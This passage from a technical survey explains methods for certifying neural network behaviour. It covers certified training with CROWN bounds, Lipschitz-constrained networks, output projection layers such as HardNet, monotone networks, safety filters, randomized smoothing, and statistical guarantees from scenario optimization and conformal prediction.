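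The loss adds a penalty to the usual prediction error. This penalty is CROWN's upper bound on the worst violation of each operating limit, averaged over all the limits. CROWN needs linear bounds for every operation, so the researchers bounded products of voltage and current above and below with planes, and replaced magnitudes such as √(a² + b²) with piecewise-linear bounds that are off by at most about 8%.

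Training took 1,000 passes through the data and introduced the penalties in stages:

1. For the first 50 passes, the network learned only from examples and ordinary penalties for violations at those examples.
2. From pass 50, the loss included worst-case violations of voltage and line-current limits.
3. From pass 300, it also included the limits on generators. Generator output depends on products of voltages and currents, so tighter ranges for these make its bounds tighter too.

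After training, α,β-CROWN bounded the worst violations by binary search. It tried to prove that a violation never exceeds some value, then lowered the value if the proof succeeded and raised it if the proof failed. The table compares networks that predict the voltage at every node, trained without and with the worst-case penalty. The figures are multiples of the grid's reference values, and those for lines compare squared currents.

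| Nodes | Voltage | Line current | Generator active power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 68.89 → 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 70.98 → 2.32 |
| 300 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 171.85 → 17.20 |
| 793 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 3,820 → 4.66 |

Much of the 150-fold reduction in the 793-node network's proved bound may come from the bound being closer to the true worst case, rather than from better behavior. In 5,000 test cases, the network's largest voltage violation was 0.01 without the penalty and 0.05 with it. The true worst case lies between the sampled maximum and the proved bound, so it is between 0.01 and 53 for the original network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the new one. A tighter bound is still valuable to a grid operator, because a bound of 53 times the nominal voltage is useless.

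A bound of 0.35 isn't good enough either, since it allows a voltage to exceed its limit by 35% of the nominal value. Giraud and colleagues note that an operator can clip generator settings to their limits but can't do this for voltages and line currents, which follow from the physics. Only the line limits of the 57-node grid had no possible violation.

Averaging the penalty over all limits also left some individual violations high. On the 118-node grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had worst-case violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but the violation for one generator reached 10.83%. A penalty on the largest violation would target such cases directly.

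Training time rose moderately, from 19.9 to 28.3 hours for the 793-node grid. Accuracy fell in one respect. The predicted voltages matched the active power demanded at individual nodes to 84.9%, down from 89.5%.

### Verifying the finished network

Certified training can make the later proof much faster, as the nearly fortyfold difference in Tjeng and colleagues' verification times showed. If training puts enough weight on the verified loss, the branch-and-bound search becomes almost unnecessary. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, interval bounds alone certified 34.61% of images for an MTL-IBP network with α = 0.5, while the best MTL-IBP result with branch and bound was 35.44%.

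A network with a low training loss still has to be verified. The bounds in the loss cover only the boxes around the training images, and each new image has its own box. If α is below 1, the mixed loss may also be lower than the true worst-case loss. In the power-grid study, the bound covers all permitted inputs, but the weights keep changing until training ends, so the developers still have to verify the final version.

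How long verification takes is partly the developer's choice, because a smaller α often improves accuracy but makes the later search longer. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that can be verified with little compute, and that long searches add little to comparisons between methods. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours and the Pareto front stayed the same. Fast verification matters even more in deployment, because a system that needs an answer within a second, such as a camera, can't wait for branch and bound. If interval bounds are enough, the system can check every input as it arrives, using about as much compute as running the network twice more, and switch to a fallback when the check fails.

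## Networks whose guarantee is built in

Certified training improves a bound, but the developer still has to verify the finished network. Some architectures avoid that step because every possible setting of their weights satisfies the property. The guarantee holds during training and after any retraining. But the designer has to choose the property first and give up every function the architecture can't represent.

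### Limiting sensitivity layer by layer

One property that a designer can build in is a limit on the Lipschitz constant L. The size of a change is usually its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, written ‖x‖ for a vector x. For a linear layer Wx + b, the bias cancels in any difference, so the constant is the norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU's constant is 1. Each layer can magnify whatever difference the previous layer passes on. For K layers this gives

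L ≤ ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the squares of the two pre-activations add up to 2(x1² + x2²). The first layer therefore lengthens every vector by √2. The output layer adds two numbers, and its norm is also √2, so L is at most 2. Since y = 0 at the origin and no point of the square is farther than √2 from it,

y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

This is better than CROWN's bound of 3, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 2.5. The bound is proportional to the output weights, so the designer can lower it by shrinking them. Multiplying them by 0.88 lowers the bound to 2.49, which proves the claim, but also lowers the true maximum from 2 to 1.76. The network can then no longer produce outputs near 2, even if the task needs them.

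If a classifier's top two scores differ by a margin M, the same constant L gives the certified radius M/(√2·L) that Chiron and colleagues use. Changing the input by δ moves the vector of scores by at most L·‖δ‖. The margin shrinks most when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, so it shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The label therefore can't change while ‖δ‖ is below the radius.

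With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. The only unknown is M, which comes from running the network once.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erases it. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

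Shrinking the output weights doesn't increase a classifier's certified radius, because it shrinks the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor. Designers therefore usually fix L at 1 and adjust the training loss. To aim for a radius ε, they penalize every example whose margin is below √2·ε. A larger ε gives larger certified radii but lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Why ReLU becomes a handicap

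The product of the norms can greatly overestimate the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves the first number and doubles the second. Each has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged. The bound is loose because the two layers stretch different directions. Orthogonal matrices avoid this, since they preserve the length of every vector. (The first layer of the running example is √2 times an orthogonal matrix.)

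Making the weights orthogonal exposes a problem with ReLU. The absolute value |x| never changes faster than x, so its constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

but both layers have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both norms down to 1 leaves a network that computes |x|/2. More layers don't solve the problem. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that if every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and the activation function is ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, the network can have a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. An inactive ReLU discards part of the signal, and later layers aren't allowed to amplify what remains.

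Their replacement, GroupSort, divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly:

1. Turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). This layer has norm 1.
2. Sort the pair, larger value first, to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Subtract the second value from the first and divide by √2. This layer also has norm 1, and the result is |x|.

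Anil and colleagues compared ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts a layer's values in groups, on cone-shaped functions of 128 inputs, where a perfect network scores 1. Three-layer networks scored 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with GroupSort on pairs and 1.00 with GroupSort on whole layers. When they trained digit classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of up to 10, the ReLU network reached only about 8. They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1, but the proof assumes a different limit on the weights from the Euclidean one that most designers use.

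ReLU can also work in a residual layer, which adds its input to its output. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1. The case of several outputs is still open.

A developer can keep a weight matrix orthogonal by training other parameters and computing the matrix from them. In two dimensions, for example, training could adjust an angle freely while the layer always rotates its input by that angle. Similar formulas exist for large matrices. They slow down training, but with most of them the developer can store the finished matrix, so running the network takes no more computation than usual. Penalizing non-orthogonal weights takes less computation but makes the weights only approximately orthogonal.

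### The largest certified networks

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed much of the computation required for training by moving each weight matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine neighboring pixels, with a step that shifts some channels by one pixel. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign.

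These changes made networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters practical. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. Each pair of figures shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Images | Radius | BRONet | LipNeXt | LipNeXt parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2%, 78.3% | 92.7%, 81.7% | 512 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2%, 54.5% | 92.7%, 55.8% | 512 million |
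| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6%, 49.1% | 63.6%, 55.2% | 512 million |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2%, 29.0% | 45.5%, 35.0% | 256 million |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3%, 40.7% | 57.0%, 41.2% | 2 billion |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | 41.0%, 22.4% | 2 billion |

On ImageNet at the smaller radius, LipNeXt has over 20 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher, although only BRONet used artificially generated training images. The last two rows come from separately trained networks. Raising the target radius from 36/255 (about 0.14) to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

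These radii are Euclidean, so they aren't directly comparable with the box radii of earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε gives a change of Euclidean length √3072·ε ≈ 55ε. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 therefore covers a box of radius 1.95/255, and also larger changes to a few pixels. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is 55.8%, about 10 points below what certified training with MTL-IBP and branch and bound achieved for boxes of radius 2/255. But its ordinary accuracy is 9 points higher, and its certificates don't need a search.

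Transformers don't fit this design, because the products in attention get steeper without limit as their factors grow. Designers can replace attention with a bounded substitute, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264, which is useless as a guarantee.

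The certificates can also be wrong in practice. A common way to compute a matrix norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flaws in a published certifier let it certify 98.42% of digit images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Small errors multiply with depth. If each of 32 layers has a norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the true constant can be as high as 1.37. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic with an approximate update, so a careful user would use higher precision to compute an upper bound on the norm of each layer's final weights.

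### Projecting the output onto what is allowed

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output changes, but not which values it can take. If a rule restricts those values, the designer can add a final layer that moves any forbidden output to a permitted one.

Suppose a network sets the power of two generators, y1 and y2, and their total must not exceed 6. The network proposes (3, 5). Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the standard formula for a single linear rule a·y ≤ b, which finds the nearest permitted point:

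new y = y − a·ReLU(a·y − b)/‖a‖².

Here a = (1, 1) and b = 6. The excess is 8 − 6 = 2, and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts 1 from each output and returns (2, 4). If the network had produced (2, 3), the ReLU would be zero and the layer would return (2, 3) unchanged.

HardNet extends the formula to several rules of the form "lower limit ≤ a·y ≤ upper limit", where both a and the limits may depend on the input. Suppose y1 − y2 must also stay between −3 and 3. HardNet moves the output only in directions that don't affect satisfied rules, so y1 − y2 stays at −2 after the correction. The guarantee is exact, apart from rounding. It requires that every input has an output that satisfies all the rules, and that the rules are linearly independent, so there can't be more two-sided rules than the network has outputs. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this limit by working with smaller subsets of the rules.

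*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) introduced an earlier, more general method with a weaker guarantee. The network predicts only some of the outputs, and a solver computes the others from the equations they must satisfy. The method then takes a few gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. Convergence is guaranteed only for linear rules, and the method stops after a fixed number of steps. On a 57-node power grid, DC3 ran about 10 times as fast as a conventional solver. In three of 100 test cases, however, its solution cost less than the optimum, by up to 5.5%, which is possible only if it slightly violated the rules.

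Min and Azizan compared the methods on optimization problems with 100 variables, constrained by 50 equations and 50 inequalities. A lower objective is better only if the solution satisfies these constraints.

| Method | Objective | Largest violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 ms |
| Penalty for violations in training | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 ms |
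| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.61 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.69 ms |

HardNet came close to the solver's objective in less than a hundredth of the solver's time, but took about 20 times as long as the plain network.

The correction should be active during training too, so that the network learns to produce outputs that are still good after correction. On a simpler problem whose optimal objective value is −15.05, Donti and colleagues reached −13.46 when they applied the correction both during and after training, and −1.39 when they applied it only after training.

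Curved rules generally need repeated corrections. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex sets by alternating between two simpler projections. Wherever the process stops, the linear equations hold exactly, but the other rules hold only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the number of steps grows. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles general nonlinear rules by replacing each one with a straight-line approximation at the current output, taking a cautious step and repeating. Violations provably shrink toward zero if, among other conditions, the slopes of the violated rules never vanish or cancel. The rule y² ≥ 1 breaks that condition at y = 0, where its slope is zero, so the method would get stuck there. A deployed system should therefore check the rules after the last step, which takes little computation for a single output, and have a fallback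 ready.

### A permitted answer can still be wrong

The corrected generator settings, (2, 4), satisfy the limit on total power, but if the right answer was (5, 1), each is off by 3. A network that always returns (0, 0) also satisfies the limit. Here the projection reduced the distance to the right answer from 4.47 to 4.24. In general, moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set, but this doesn't bound the error that remains.

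Constraints can improve average accuracy. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 examples from the middle of an interval and tested them on the whole interval. The mean squared error was 1.85 for a plain network and 0.16 for HardNet, which was given the permitted output range at every input. The test error does not bound HardNet's worst-case error.

An output layer can bound the error only if the permitted set is small and contains the right answer. For example, if a trusted formula g(x) is always within 0.1 of the right answer, the layer can clip the network's output to between g(x) − 0.1 and g(x) + 0.1. The error is then at most 0.2. Using g alone would guarantee an error of at most 0.1, so adding the network is worthwhile only if it improves average accuracy.

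### Monotone networks

Monotonicity is awkward to verify after training but easy to build in. If all the weights are non-negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can't lower the output. To make the output fall as some input rises, a designer can reverse the sign of that input's weights in the first layer. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that such sign constraints add no trainable parameters. The constrained network also runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

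The difficulty is again expressive power. With non-negative weights, a ReLU network can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It can't represent min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then levels off. Negative weights offer a way out, because two decreasing steps in a row make an increasing one:

min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. An older design takes a maximum over minima of linear functions. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), it dates from 1997, and a smoother version from 2024 is easier to train. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies safety with a related architecture that applies monotone subnetworks to the largest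 of several weighted sums and takes the minimum of the results.

Monotone networks make other proofs easier. If the output rises with every input, its largest value on a box is at the top corner and its smallest is at the bottom corner, so running the network at those two corners gives the exact range. But the designer must be sure of the direction of each input's effect. The running example isn't monotone in x2, so a network built to be monotone in both inputs couldn't reproduce it with any amount of training data.

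### Safety filters

The designer of a controller can add a safety filter that checks the network's commands, without changing the network. The filter passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as necessary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that this works regardless of how the controller was designed, so the network can be a transformer or anything else that verifiers can't handle.

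Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive only in safe states. The filter requires that

the rate of change of h is at least −α·h,

where α is a positive number. Near the boundary of the safe set, h is small, so the system may approach the boundary only slowly. Suppose a robot is d meters from a wall and the network chooses its speed v toward the wall. With h = d, the rule becomes v ≤ α·d. If α is 0.5 per second and d is 10, the filter lowers a command of 8 meters per second to 5 and leaves a command of 3 unchanged. The robot can get closer and closer to the wall but never reaches it.

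The guarantee can be adjusted through α, with a larger value making the filter intervene later and more abruptly. α must also suit how often the filter acts. If the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and α is 20, a robot 1 meter from the wall may move at 20 meters per second and travel 2 meters before the next check.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it needs distance to brake, h = d is not a valid choice, because the robot may already be moving too fast to stop when the filter intervenes. A valid h leaves at least one acceptable command in every state of the safe set, and finding such an h requires a model of the physics. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) constructs h from a convex set in which the system can always remain. The filter tolerates disturbances up to a known size, and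 one parameter sets how aggressively it intervenes. It solves a small optimization problem at every step. The paper also presents a faster, learned approximation, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

Engineers have put such a filter on a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports.

A filter that only reacts can make a system inefficient. Min and Azizan steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. Adding a conventional filter to a controller that ignored the obstacles kept the vehicle safe at an average cost of 948. They then built the same safety condition into the network's output layer and trained the network with it. This also produced no violations, reduced the average cost to 519, and cut the time needed to compute the commands from 579 milliseconds to 2.7.

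### Design or search

| Design | What it guarantees | Cost at run time | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | A limit on how fast outputs change | One run | Which size of change matters |
| HardNet | Linear limits on the outputs | A closed formula | Compatible, independent limits for every input |
| DC3, Πnet, HardNet++ | More general limits, some only approximately | Repeated corrections | Formulas for the limits, and conditions for convergence |
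| Monotone network | Outputs never fall when chosen inputs rise | One run | The direction of each effect |
| Safety filter | The modeled system stays in a safe set | Often an optimization problem per step | The physics and a valid barrier function |

None of these designs needs branch and bound, and the computation they need doesn't depend on the number of unstable neurons. Verifiers had difficulty with vision transformers of 76,000 parameters, while a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters certifies images in a single run. But a verifier can check a property that nobody thought of until after training, whereas extending a built-in guarantee to a new property requires changing the network and usually retraining it.

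Property 1 of ACAS Xu caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1500 in certain encounters, and an output layer can enforce this by clipping the score in those encounters. Property 3 forbids that score from being the lowest. This is not a single linear rule, because any of the other four scores may be lower. The designer can instead require something slightly stronger, that the score for "clear of conflict" exceed the average of the other four by a small amount, which ensures that at least one of them is lower. This rule is linear, so HardNet's formula enforces it in every covered encounter and after every retraining.

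Local robustness doesn't fit this approach, because it compares outputs at different inputs and the layer handles one input at a time. The layer may also reduce robustness. It switches on at the edge of the region that property 3 covers, so two almost identical encounters on either side of that edge can produce different advice.

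## Guarantees that hold with a chosen probability

Built-in guarantees restrict the architecture, and verifiers need a formula for every operation in the network. A user who accepts a small, known chance of failure can avoid both restrictions, because many statistical guarantees only require running the network on random inputs. The user can lower that chance by using more computing time.

The chosen probability of error can refer to different things. In randomized smoothing, it is the chance that unrepresentative samples produced a wrong certificate. A correct certificate covers every change to the input within its radius. Most other sampling methods carry the same risk, and they also leave a small share of the inputs unprotected even when the samples are representative.

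### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a second classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Running f on a finite number of noisy copies of x and taking the most common label gives an estimate of g's output.

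A small change to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a small distance. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f can't label them very differently on average. Suppose f gives the top label to at least a share p of the copies, with p above 1/2. After a change of Euclidean length r, that share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share stays above 1/2, so the label can't change, as long as r is less than

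R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. The top label keeps at least 91% of the vote after a change of length 0.5, and at least 63% after a change of length 1.

The proof shows that, of all classifiers with a share p at x, the one that would lose the most votes is linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Since such a classifier exists, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. The formula treats all other labels as one label. If q is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

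This argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so f can have any activation function and any size. But f has to classify noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same amount of noise. More noise increases the radius for a given p but hides more of the image. The table gives their results for full-size ImageNet photos, with the best σ for each radius.

| Euclidean radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
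|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

These figures come from 500 test images, so they could be off by about 4 percentage points. Even so, smoothing certified a clearly larger share of images at radius 1 in 2019 than LipNeXt did in 2026 (22.4%), though LipNeXt's certificates don't depend on random sampling.

### Where the statistics enter

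If p is a true lower bound, the certificate covers every change shorter than R, including one designed by an attacker who knows all the weights. Only the estimate of p is statistical, because nobody can compute exactly how often a large network returns a given label under noise.

For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on how often the network assigns that label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. For example, if 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the bound is about 0.990. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

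The number of copies also limits the radius. If all N copies get the same label, the best lower bound is p = β^(1/N), where β is the permitted chance of error. With β = 0.001 this gives the following limits:

| Copies | Best possible p | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

In the last row, ten times the computation increases the radius by only 14%. Classifying an image without a certificate takes much less computation. Classifying an ImageNet image with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

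An attacker can exploit these abstentions with a change slightly shorter than R, which can bring the vote close to a tie so that the system keeps refusing to answer. The noise must also be unpredictable to the attacker, because someone who knows it in advance could search for an image that fools f on those particular copies. The chance of error applies to each certificate separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

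### Why boxes are harder in high dimensions

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a Euclidean ball, while most verification benchmarks use boxes, whose corners are √d·ε from the center for d inputs. Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone can't certify anything beyond the ball, so the box has to fit inside it:

ε ≤ R/√d.

For R = 1.16, this allows a box radius of 0.041 for a digit image with 784 pixels and 0.021, or 5.3/255, for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. For an ImageNet photo with 150,528 values, it allows a box radius of only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale.

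Larger images tolerate more noise, which can offset this loss. Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can also double without hiding more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' largest ImageNet radius, 3, still corresponds to a box of only 2/255, and they certified 12% of the images at that radius.

Randomized smoothing can also use non-Gaussian noise, or apply noise to something other than the input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the argument and applies it to training labels, to certify that an attacker who flips a limited number of them can't change a prediction.

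### Counting violations among random inputs

Safety rules and error limits usually cover a whole operating range instead of a small ball. A simple test draws N independent inputs from the distribution expected in operation and checks the property on each. If more than a share δ of inputs violated the property, the chance that all N samples pass would be less than (1 − δ)^N. So if a user picks N such that

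(1 − δ)^N ≤ β

and sees no violation, the violation probability is at most δ with confidence 1 − β. For δ = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, that takes 13,809 samples.

The required number of samples does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. Raising the confidence by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of samples, but that number also grows in proportion to 1/δ. With β = 10⁻⁶, reducing δ to one in a billion requires 13.8 billion samples without a violation.

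If k of the N samples violate the property, δ has to satisfy a longer condition:

the sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i)·δ^i·(1 − δ)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With one violation, the guarantee above requires about 16,700 samples instead of 13,809. The user must fix N in advance. Drawing new batches until one of them passes would make the stated confidence meaningless.

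In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) applied this condition to three simulated cars that must not collide. A network had learned a set of supposedly safe starting states, each described by nine numbers. They simulated the controller from 3,684,118 random states in the set and found 731 failures. At 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ lowers that share only to 99.974%. An earlier method, which could certify only sets with no failures in the sample, gave 99.999% safety. Accepting the slightly weaker guarantee enlarged the certified set by about 45%.

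### The same guarantee for a safe and an unsafe network

The running example satisfies y ≤ 2.5 everywhere. The altered version with the steep extra neuron reaches 4 in one corner and violates the claim on about three in ten million inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, both networks will almost certainly pass a test with 13,809 samples. We would then conclude that at most 0.1% of inputs violate the claim, which is true of both networks.

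*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) defines two robustness levels that capture this difference. The safety level of an output is its margin below the limit, here 2.5 − y, so a violation has a negative level. The deterministic robustness level is the lowest safety level over all inputs. The probabilistic robustness level is the highest value that the safety level reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, the probabilistic level is about 0.504 for both networks, but the deterministic level is 0.5 for the original and −1.5 for the altered one.

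Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty often describes reality better than worst-case uncertainty. This is plausible for sensor noise, which is not chosen to make the network fail, though the user still needs a good model of the noise distribution. Random uncertainty is a poor description of an attacker, who can choose the worst input.

A verifier can also bound the violation probability without sampling, as in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. It splits the input set and adds up the probabilities of the parts proved safe. For the false claim y ≤ 1.5 in the running example, CROWN proves y ≤ 4/3 when x1 is negative, so at most half of the square violates the claim. Further splits bring the bound toward the true share, 9/64 or about 14%. The bound is proved, so it has no confidence level, but computing it has the same scaling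 problems as other branch-and-bound methods.

### Letting the samples set the limit

Scenario optimization uses the samples to choose a limit, or some other set of parameters, and then bounds the probability that a new input will violate it. In the simplest case, it chooses the smallest limit that none of the N sampled outputs exceeds, which is the largest sampled output. The condition (1 − δ)^N ≤ β still applies. With 13,809 random points in the running example, the largest output will typically be about 1.9997. The user can then say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at least 99.9% of inputs give an output no higher than this limit.

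Fitting more parameters takes more samples, because a flexible shape can wrap tightly around the samples and exclude many other points. If the constraints are convex in d parameters, a sufficient number is

N ≥ 2(ln(1/β) + d)/δ.

For δ = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 30,000 samples for one parameter and 228,000 for a hundred. The shape also matters, because a ball around the sampled outputs may extend into the unsafe region even if none of those outputs are in it. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore choose the shape and test its safety in a single optimization.

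*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that offers both scenario optimization and an older method, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. DKW estimates the whole distribution of safety levels to within an error e, which takes ln(2/β)/(2e²) samples. The paper tests both methods on three problems with β = 0.001.

| Problem | Requirement | DKW samples | Scenario samples | Met? |
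|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network with heavy-tailed inputs | Output within 20,000 of the origin, 99.9% of the time | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | Yes |
| Digit classifier with noisy pixels | Still reads a 7 as a 7, 99% of the time | 38,005 | 1,251 | No |
| Taxiing aircraft with a noisy camera | Within 1 meter of the centerline after 100 meters, 90% of the time | 381 | 126 | No |

The scenario counts are cautious. For a single limit, the exact condition requires 6,905 samples in the first problem, not 12,510.

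The toolbox can also calculate which limit the network does meet. In the first problem, DKW reduced the limit from 20,000 to 767, while scenario optimization, which has to include the most extreme sample, reduced it only to 16,221. However, the DKW guarantee needs correcting from 99.9% to 99.8%, because its estimate can be off by e = 0.001.

For the aircraft, the limits rose to 1.9 meters with DKW and 2.25 meters with scenario optimization. Because e was 0.1 in this case, DKW guarantees only 80%. These limits describe what the system can do, but the aircraft still failed its original requirement.

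### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a network's predictions, using cases for which the right answer is known. Suppose a network estimates how many hours of life an aircraft component has left. The user collects N calibration cases that the network never saw in training and gives each a score, here the size of the error. For a failure rate δ, the margin is the score with rank

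⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and 99% coverage, the rank is 1000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 12 hours, the network's estimate plus or minus 12 hours will contain the true value for a new component with probability at least 99%.

This works because the new case's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. Ties can only raise that chance. This requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from one source are exchangeable, but cases from last year's components and this year's redesigned ones generally aren't.

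The 99% is an average over all possible calibration sets. For any particular set, the coverage is a fixed but unknown number, and the chance that it is below 99% is about 46%. In one set out of 20, it is below roughly 98.4%. A user who wants 99% coverage with 99.9% confidence can use the 998th smallest score. Lin and Bansal showed that this reasoning gives the same formula as scenario optimization with k violations, and that conformal prediction can in general be rewritten as a scenario problem.

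Verification tools use the method to estimate the set of outputs a network can produce. They don't need true answers, because the score can measure how far a sampled output lies outside a candidate set. Enlarging the set by the chosen score gives a region that contains a new output with the desired probability. If each output consists of many values, such as the pixels of an image, the score should be the largest distance by which any value lies outside the set. With a separate 99% guarantee for each pixel, 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel output could fall outside their bounds on average.

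Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a mode of the verifier NNV whose guarantees hold with a chosen probability. It works with any architecture, and its running time depends on how long the network takes to run. They used it on large networks that mark regions in lung X-rays and that exact analysis can't handle. Ladner and colleagues note that it scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's star sets. If the estimated output region contains no unsafe outputs, NNV or n2v may report the property as verified, even though the outputs left out of the region could be the unsafe ones.

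### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

A verifier can also use samples for only part of its calculation, such as the ranges that CROWN needs for the inner neurons. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, allow a bound to have exceptions. They run up to 350,000 random inputs through the network and use the smallest and largest observed values of each neuron as its range. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. Computing the sampled ranges takes a few milliseconds on a GPU.

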